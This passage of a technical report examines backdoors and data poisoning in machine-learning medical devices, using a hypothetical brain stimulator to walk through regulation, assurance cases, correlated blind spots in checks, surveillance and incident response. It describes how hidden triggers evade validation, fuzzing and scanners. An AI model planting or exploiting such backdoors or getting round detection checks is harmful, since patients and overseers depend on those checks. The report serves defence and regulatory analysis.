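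The FDA wants test data to generally come from different sites than the training data and to be inaccessible to the developers. This is a useful defence against a coordinator who poisons one hospital's recordings without adding a trigger, because the coordinator cannot also alter the test set to hide the damage. It does not help against a backdoor, because clean test data will not activate it.

The suggested controls vary in how well they fit the problem:

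| Control in the draft | What it offers against a tampered model |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic hashes | Show that data has not changed since somebody hashed it |
| Data cleaning and anomaly detection | Can find some poisoned records, but miss others |
| Adversarial training | Mainly makes a model more resistant to misleading inputs |
| Secure multi-party computation | Keeps each hospital's data private, which can also hide poisoned data |
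| Watermarking | Helps prove who owns a model |
| Performance monitoring | Can reveal lasting errors if the monitor has a reliable standard for comparison |

The minimum security tests in FDA's draft are penetration testing, in which people try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which a program feeds it malformed or unexpected data. Both are worthwhile, but neither is likely to find a backdoor in the model's weights.

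Suppose the trigger is a square of nine bright pixels in one corner, and it works if each pixel is in the brightest tenth of its range. An image of random pixels has a chance of

(1/10)⁹ = 1 in a billion

of containing it. At 100 images a second, a fuzz test would take about 116 days on average to produce one. The tester would also have to notice that the answer was wrong, which is difficult when the rest of the image is random noise.

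The draft guidance already seems to influence FDA's reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some about data poisoning. This is one law firm's experience, reported without a count, but it suggests that device makers should prepare answers before the guidance is final.

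The law firm also describes AAMI CR515, a 2025 report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The report lists 15 types of threat, including poisoned data, poisoned model parameters and compromised machine-learning libraries. Of the US documents discussed here, it most closely matches the supply chain in this threat model. FDA recognised it in March 2026, so a maker can cite it in an application but does not have to use it.

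The most recent FDA document, the August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, has no legal force. FDA has not decided how its expectations apply to device makers that do not control their foundation models, so these makers would benefit from discussing their supplier arrangements with FDA before applying.

### The European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. Makers must protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended, and their quality systems must cover how they select and control suppliers. The regulation does not mention data poisoning. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which covers laboratory tests, has similar software requirements.

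Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if it needs an independent conformity assessment, as implanted stimulators and most diagnostic software do. Manufacturers could dispute when such measures are "appropriate", but one that built its decoder on a public model would struggle to explain why model poisoning was not relevant.

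The Act also requires the maker's technical documentation to describe, where relevant, any pre-trained systems the maker used and how it modified them, the provenance of the training data, and the labelling procedures. This covers much of what an AI bill of materials would contain, although the Act does not require a machine-readable list. The documentation must also state what the system is designed to optimise for, which gives an assessor a legal basis for asking about the training objective, including the penalty on current in the stimulator's controller.

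The Act also requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's maker the necessary information and technical access. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A university that published a small EEG model under an open licence would probably be exempt, so the stimulator's maker could still lack the model's training records.

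None of the high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were originally due to apply to AI in products covered by existing safety laws on August 2, 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in these products, and to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring.

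Whether Article 15 will apply directly to a device maker depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists medical devices. The 2024 text put them in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply directly. Products in Section B are largely exempt from those duties until the EU writes equivalent ones into the law for that product. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which would mean that Article 15 would not apply directly to the stimulator. A maker should check the current annex before planning for 2028.

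### The United Kingdom, the international forum and neural devices

In 2021 FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The second calls for good software engineering and security practices, including steps to ensure data authenticity and integrity. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, published its own version in January 2025. These principles are voluntary and very general. An assessor could cite them when requesting data records, but could not use them to pass or fail a model.

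A few rules are specific to neural devices, but they address problems other than supply-chain compromise. FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis or amputation covers laboratory tests and clinical trials. It is nonbinding and older than section 524B. The EU's device regulation extends to equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even if it has no medical purpose. Privacy laws in Colorado and California limit what companies may do with neural data, such as brain recordings, but do not require anyone to check whether the data has been poisoned.

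In its general cybersecurity guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to provide a way to verify that information from a device is authentic. It gives the link between an implanted neurostimulator and the clinician's programmer as an example of where false data could harm a patient. This request concerns communication with a finished device. None of the rules discussed here was written specifically for tampering with the model inside a neural device.

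### Which rules reach each entry point

The table shows how these texts apply to the stimulator's supply chain. The AI Act entries assume that medical devices remain in Section A, and none of the requirements they list takes effect before August 2028.

| Entry point | Binding US law | FDA guidance and drafts, AAMI report | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | General risk management | The draft names data poisoning and asks about data sources | AI Act: provenance records, measures against data poisoning |
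| Maker's own recordings | Risk management, design validation | The draft asks about sites, annotators and version control | The same AI Act duties |
| Training objective and code | Design controls | Assessment of all software; AAMI lists compromised libraries | AI Act: a statement of what the system optimises for |
| Downloaded weights | Supplier controls; perhaps the bill of materials | Assessment of third-party software; AAMI lists model poisoning | AI Act: records of pre-trained systems, measures against model poisoning |
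| Converted decoder | Design validation | The draft asks how the tested and released versions differ | Device regulation: software verification and validation |
| Update server and tablet | Section 524B: secure processes and patches | Signed updates and a description of the update path | Device regulation: protection against unauthorised access |
| Calibration in the clinic | Section 524B, in general terms | User authentication, checks that values are within safe limits | Device regulation: protection against unauthorised access |

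US law is strongest on the update route, which attackers could use against any connected device. It is weakest on the two sources of recordings, which had the highest exploitability ratings in the stimulator's threat model. A maker could fully comply with section 524B without checking any training recordings for tampering.

### The dispute over mandatory testing

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, because a poisoned model can pass ordinary validation. In their scenarios, hospitals take months or years to notice the harm. If testing is voluntary, a manufacturer can avoid paying for it and still show accuracy as good as that of a competitor that tests.

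Device makers can object that the regulatory burden is already growing. According to Hogan Lovells, companies are often surprised by the depth of FDA's questions, even about products whose only connection is a USB port. A small company may have only one or two people who could run a backdoor test, and they would have to repeat it after each retraining.

Supplier secrecy is a harder problem. FDA accepts that licences and supplier agreements may prevent a maker from controlling source code. They may also prevent it from controlling a foundation model's training data. If the supplier offers the model only as an online service, the maker cannot inspect its weights or plant a test backdoor in a copy. A strict testing rule could then exclude such models from medical devices. Supporters of the rule might think that right for an implant, but it would be harder to justify for software whose every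 answer a clinician checks.

The two sides also need to agree on what the test would measure. "Adversarial testing" often means altering inputs to fool an untampered model, and a model can do well on that test while containing a backdoor. A test for backdoors covers only the kinds the testers thought of, and the undetectability theorem rules out a scan that would catch every attacker. If regulators published a fixed set of triggers, suppliers could tune their models to pass, much as the TrojAI teams could fit their detectors to the programme's test models.

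A narrower rule would avoid most of these objections. Regulators could require makers to plant known backdoors in copies of any model they train or fine-tune, and to report how many their own checks found. For the stimulator, 30 backdoored and 30 clean copies would take 60 hours of computing to train, at one hour each. Training 60 copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model from scratch would cost about $72 million, at the earlier estimate of $1.2 million a run, so for large models the rule would have to cover only fine-tuning. For any part of a model that the maker did not train, the rule could require a signed statement from the supplier or an entry of "unknown".

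FDA could do this for cyber devices without a new statute. It can already add security requirements by regulation under the fourth duty in section 524B, but it does not have to.

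## Building the assurance case and acting when it fails

The maker of the hypothetical stimulator has to decide whether its records and test results justify putting the decoder into 2,000 patients. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so a reviewer can challenge it before release. If part of the reasoning later proves wrong, the maker can use the case to find which other claims depended on it.

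### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) quotes the standard definition, which limits an assurance case to a defined application in a defined environment. A security case is an assurance case whose claims are about security.

Suppose the maker claims that the current never exceeds a patient's limit. The evidence might be 10,000 tests in which engineers fed extreme requests into the controller that enforces the limits. The argument connects this evidence to the claim, for example by explaining that current has no other route to the electrodes. Without the argument, a reviewer knows only that the controller passed its tests. Writing the argument down also tends to expose unstated assumptions, a benefit that *Artificial intelligence in health care* stresses.

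Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) give the closest worked example in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their device is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's glucose and doses insulin automatically. They split the main claim into one that the glucose predictions are good enough and another that the dosing is safe if the predictions are right. To support the first claim, they trained a neural network and checked mathematically whether it obeyed rules of physiology, such as the rule that insulin lowers glucose. They also require the controller to interrupt dosing safely whenever it cannot guarantee trustworthy control.

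That split suits accidental errors better than sabotage, because an attacker tries to make the predictions wrong. A security case also needs a part that holds whatever the model does, which for the stimulator is the safety envelope.

Another method, AMLAS from the University of York, covers learned components in general. It has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies it to emergency braking in cars. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS principles to a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and counted them in recorded intensive-care data. Clinicians had made one of the four at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original model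 would have done so at 20,079, and a version retrained with a penalty for these decisions at 18,929.

The improvement was modest, and no patient received the model's treatment. But the count can help detect a tampered objective because it doesn't depend on the training reward. The stimulator's maker could count how often symptoms stay high for ten minutes while the current is below half the patient's usual value. Festor and colleagues set their penalty by trial and error. A reviewer should expect a record of such choices, since an attacker would edit the same numbers.

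### A short case for the stimulator

The main claim is that tampering with the decoder, at any point from the public recordings to the latest update, will not expose a patient to unacceptable harm. The claim applies only to patients whose clinician has reviewed their current limits within the past year. All the test results in the table are invented.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | The claim fails if |
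|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nobody altered the recordings in a way that changes treatment | Signed manifest; reviewers found 24 of 30 planted files; retraining without each site in turn barely changed the current | Unknown recordings behind the public model; a trigger would not show up in the retraining test | A site reports altered files, or leaving one out shifts the current by over 0.2 mA |
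| Objective | Training balanced symptoms against current as clinicians had approved | A second controller, trained from the written specification, requests the same current within 0.1 mA | Simulated patients may respond differently from real ones | The controllers diverge, or patients do clearly better on fixed stimulation |
| Code | The approved code produced these weights | A repeat on a separate computer gave identical weights | Both computers may have used the same tampered package | A repeat differs, or a package's supplier reports a break-in |
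| Weights | Every implant runs the approved decoder | Signatures, repeated conversion, start-up checks | The approved decoder may contain a backdoor | A hash does not match, or somebody steals the signing key |
| Inspection | The decoder has no backdoor of the kinds tested | The scanner caught 30 of 30 planted backdoors and flagged 1 of 30 clean copies | A miss rate of up to 10% for those kinds, unknown for others | A planted backdoor of a tested kind gets through |
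| Runtime limits | No request can move the current outside the patient's limits | 10,000 extreme requests, all blocked | Undertreatment within the limits | One update can change both the decoder and the limits |
| Updates | The implant accepts only approved files, and the clinic can always restore fixed stimulation | Test implants rejected forged and outdated files; all 50 returned to fixed stimulation | An older decoder may have the same backdoor | One return fails, or the fixed setting is out of date |

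Patients have already received adaptive stimulation with a minimum current. In a feasibility trial, *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, researchers kept the current between half and all of each patient's usual value so that treatment never stopped. Earlier research had found limited benefit from a range that went down to zero. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes Medtronic's approved algorithm, which also adjusts stimulation between a lower and an upper limit. These trials show that adaptive treatment is possible with a minimum current, but they did not test whether the minimum holds up against an attack.

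### How a reviewer attacks the case

Reviewers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In a case for a small drone, the claim was that the battery had enough charge for the flight, and the defeater was "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories, including faulty logic, changed operating conditions and weak evidence. They had only six safety arguments to work from, including some of their own about drones, so a reviewer should use the list as a prompt. Several of their logical errors could easily appear in the stimulator's case:

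- Arguing from ignorance: the scanner found no backdoor, so the decoder has none.
- Mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one: every file has a valid signature, so the device is secure.
- Fallacy of composition: the public model and the adapter each passed inspection, so the two are safe together.
- Faulty analogy: calibration weakened a backdoor in a scalp-EEG decoder, so it will do the same in the implant.

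The team then has to answer each defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced general models, lets the team either refute a defeater with evidence or accept it and change the argument or the system. The case remains incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

To keep these decisions from getting lost, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. For the stimulator, one card could record the doubt "unless the public model already contained a backdoor", who raised it, and which decoder versions it affects. The response might be a comparison with a decoder trained without the public model. The card would also state the remaining risk and what would reopen the question, such as a break-in at the site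 that hosts the model. With that entry, the Hugging Face disclosure of July 2026 would have reopened the card the same day. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards in two case studies but have not tested them with users, so it's not yet clear whether the cards improve reviews.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Suppose five checks each catch 60% of tampered decoders. If their misses were independent, all five would miss a given decoder with a probability of

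0.4⁵ = about 1%

Now suppose that 30% of tampered decoders come from recordings that somebody poisoned before anyone hashed them, and that all five checks only compare files with earlier copies. None of the checks can catch that 30%. To catch 60% overall, each must catch about 86% of the rest, and the share that all five miss is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.14⁵ = about 30%

One check alone would miss 40%, so the other four reduce the misses by only ten percentage points, to 30%. A sixth check that catches just half of the poisoned recordings would lower the miss rate to 15%.

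The stimulator's signed manifest, training record, repeated conversion and start-up check all have this blind spot. Test results can also share a blind spot. If the same engineer designs every planted trigger, good results from the data reviewers, the scanner and the runtime monitor may all depend on one person's idea of what a trigger looks like, so another team should design some of the triggers.

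Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is sufficient. A reviewer can test the combination by taking one attack at a time and crossing out the evidence that the attack would leave unchanged. For example, if a research coordinator adds a trigger to new recordings, the reviewer crosses out the signatures, the repeated training run and the accuracy figures. That leaves the data review, the scan and the runtime protections.

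### How much evidence to require

Bagheri and colleagues note that FDA guidance suggests submitting assurance cases for medical devices, but no standard discussed here sets pass marks for resistance to tampering. The grades below therefore combine the evidence on each control, and the numbers are open to argument. A device's grade depends on how much it does before a person can intervene and how badly a wrong output could hurt the patient.

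| Criterion | A clinician checks every result | The device acts, but staff can correct it before serious harm | The device acts alone and could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoors the checks must catch | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Miss rate this still allows, for those kinds | Up to 26% | Up to 10% | Up to 5% |
| Base model of unknown origin | Acceptable if the case records it | Only for a clear clinical gain | Only for a clear clinical gain, with limits that hold for any output |
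| Human review | Staff catch at least 75% of planted errors | Staff catch planted errors in time to correct them | Does not count as protection |
| Limits separate from the model | Optional | Required | Required, with a floor and a ceiling for each patient |
| Fallback | Staff work without the software | Tested at every site | Tested in every implant before surgery |
| Time to identify all affected patients | One week | One day | One hour |
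| Reviewer of the case | Another team at the company | Outside expert | Outside expert who also plants backdoors |

An advisory image reader would normally belong in the left-hand column and the stimulator in the right-hand one. Suppose a backdoor makes the image reader label 36 of 40 targeted pneumonia scans "clear" in a month. If radiologists catch 75% of those errors, nine reach patients. The hospital can also switch the software off the same day and keep reading scans without it. Nobody reviews the stimulator's decisions in real time, and switching it off could itself hurt the patient.

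Image-reading software needs a stricter grade if it decides which scans radiologists read first, or if a missed finding could kill a patient within hours. Staff may also come to trust it too much. If radiologists caught only 25% of its errors, 27 errors would reach patients, and the software would no longer meet the criterion for human review.

### Watching for patterns across patients

After release, a clinic may see one patient get worse and reasonably blame the disease. Abtahi and colleagues point out that when a vendor's model is poisoned, no single institution sees the full pattern. The maker therefore has to combine reports from many clinics, and can use a staged release to get a comparison group.

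Suppose 2% of patients a month normally report a decline their clinic cannot explain. The maker gives version 5 of the decoder to 500 patients and leaves the other 1,500 on version 4. It expects 10 reports a month from the first group and gets 22. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one month in 1,000. A clinic with 20 patients on version 5 would see about 0.9 reports a month instead of 0.4, a difference nobody would notice.

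The maker should also compare patients by age, sex, hospital and type of electrode, because an attacker may target one group. If it makes 20 comparisons a month and investigates any difference that would occur by chance no more than one time in 20, it should expect about one false alarm a month. Waiting for a second month of data before investigating would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay help for patients who really are undertreated.

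If two versions of a model contain the same backdoor, comparing them may reveal nothing. Reports about other companies' products could then help. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) uses public data on recalls, adverse events and known vulnerabilities to study threats to these devices, and a maker can search the same kinds of records. But a report that mentions only "worsening tremor" won't identify the model involved.

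### Responding to a suspect decoder

Once the maker suspects version 5, it has to protect patients without destroying the evidence:

1. Clinics switch patients to fixed stimulation and leave the implants on.
2. The maker stops all updates, retraining and automatic deletion of records.
3. Clinics copy the decoder, settings, calibration file, logs and stored signals from affected implants. They hash the copies and give one set to somebody outside the engineering team.
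4. Investigators work out where the tampering could have entered and which other versions and products share that source.
5. The maker informs patients, clinics, regulators and the base model's supplier.
6. Engineers train a replacement, rebuild the assurance case and release the new version in stages.

Switching to fixed stimulation changes only a setting, so it leaves the suspect software in place. Loading an earlier version could overwrite it, so the copying comes before any change of software. The stored signals may contain the trigger, without which investigators may be unable to reproduce the fault. Ten minutes of signal, at 250 two-byte measurements a second, takes 300 kilobytes of memory per channel, which the maker has to reserve when it designs the implant.

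An earlier version is safe only if the maker built it before the tampering entered the supply chain:

| Where the tampering entered | Versions affected | Latest safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion software, replaced for version 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Hospital recordings, added in version 3 | 3, 4 and 5 | 2 |
| Public model, used from the start | All | None |

Early in an investigation, nobody knows which row applies. A backdoor may lie dormant through several versions until its trigger appears, so the date when patients began to get worse is not a reliable guide. Fixed stimulation does not use the decoder, so it's the safest choice until investigators find the source.

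### The danger of switching off an implant

Stopping deep brain stimulation suddenly can be fatal. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a guideline of the German Society of Neurology, describes a withdrawal syndrome that begins within hours to days, with fever and severe loss of movement. Adjusting medication is not enough to treat it. The guideline cites one centre where 15 of 434 patients went without stimulation for two to three months because infections forced surgeons to remove parts of the implant. Three developed the syndrome, and two of them died.

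*Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues, 2026) followed 210 patients. The battery shut down in 28 of them, and three of those 28 needed intensive care. The paper calls this outcome rare, at 1.4% of all patients, but most of the 210 never lost stimulation. For a maker considering switching off implants, the relevant share is 3 of 28, or about 11%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%.

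A clinician can quickly restart a working implant, but a dead battery has to be replaced or recharged, so the 11% figure should not be used to predict the risk of a planned pause. The risk is still too high to switch off 2,000 implants as a precaution. The guideline lists possible risk factors, including older age, more than five years with the implant and more than 15 years of disease. Clinics could contact patients with these factors first, although the guideline rates the evidence as weak.

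Fixed stimulation uses more energy than adaptive stimulation, so a battery that was due to last another year may run out sooner and cause the withdrawal the clinic was trying to avoid. The guideline recommends battery checks every three to six months, depending on how long ago the patient had surgery. After switching patients to fixed stimulation, the clinic should recalculate when each battery will run out.

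### Telling others and retraining

If the public model is the likely source, the maker's other products may be affected. Its bill of materials should show which ones use that model, but it can't show which other companies do. Abtahi and colleagues warn that a vendor has reasons to deny or conceal a compromise, and that contracts can prevent a thorough investigation. The maker should therefore send the suspect file's hash to the repository and regulators as well as the supplier. Other companies can then check their own copies without seeing any patient data.

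Patients need clear instructions more than a technical explanation. The notice should tell them to keep the stimulator on, describe the symptoms that need urgent care and give a phone number that someone answers at night. A message that only mentions "a possible cyberattack" might frighten some patients into switching off the implant. The maker can notify people before it has proof, telling them what it suspects, what it has ruled out and when it will write again. If patients are being undertreated, each week of waiting prolongs the harm. A recall would mostly mean correcting the software while the device stays implanted, since removing the device would also stop the treatment.

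Engineers should replace the suspect decoder rather than just clean it, because nobody can yet certify that a cleaned model is free of its backdoor. They need to train the replacement from sources that predate the tampering or have no connection with it. They should also be careful with recordings made while the suspect decoder was running, because these show how patients responded to the wrong current, and a controller trained on them might learn to deliver the same current.

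### Privacy during an investigation

Investigators need health data from many patients to find a pattern among them. Privacy laws limit who can see this data, which also protects patients if an intruder still has access to the maker's systems. According to Abtahi and colleagues, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospitals use records for their operations or for research under conditions that can include ethics approval, removal of identifying details and data-use agreements.

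Abtahi and colleagues describe a circular problem in addition to hospitals' fear of breaking these rules. A hospital may need evidence of an attack to justify the analysis that would produce that evidence. They consider the obstacles practical but surmountable, because HIPAA and its EU counterpart, the GDPR, both allow data processing for legitimate security interests. They describe this as their own interpretation, not legal advice.

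For routine surveillance, each clinic could send the maker only two numbers per decoder version: how many patients use it and how many have had unexplained declines. Those counts are enough to compare versions 4 and 5. Very small clinics would have to pool theirs, because a report of one patient and one decline could identify somebody. Investigators can't reconstruct a trigger from counts, so they also need recordings from some of the affected patients. Asking permission for these before surgery is much quicker than asking during an emergency.

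Investigations that cross borders are harder still. The European Health Data Space will connect health data systems in 27 countries, covering about 450 million people. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that national authorities could look for anomalies together and might find them earlier than one central body would. They also estimate, from judgement rather than measurement, that privacy protections could delay detection there by 12 to 24 months. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules for the data space.
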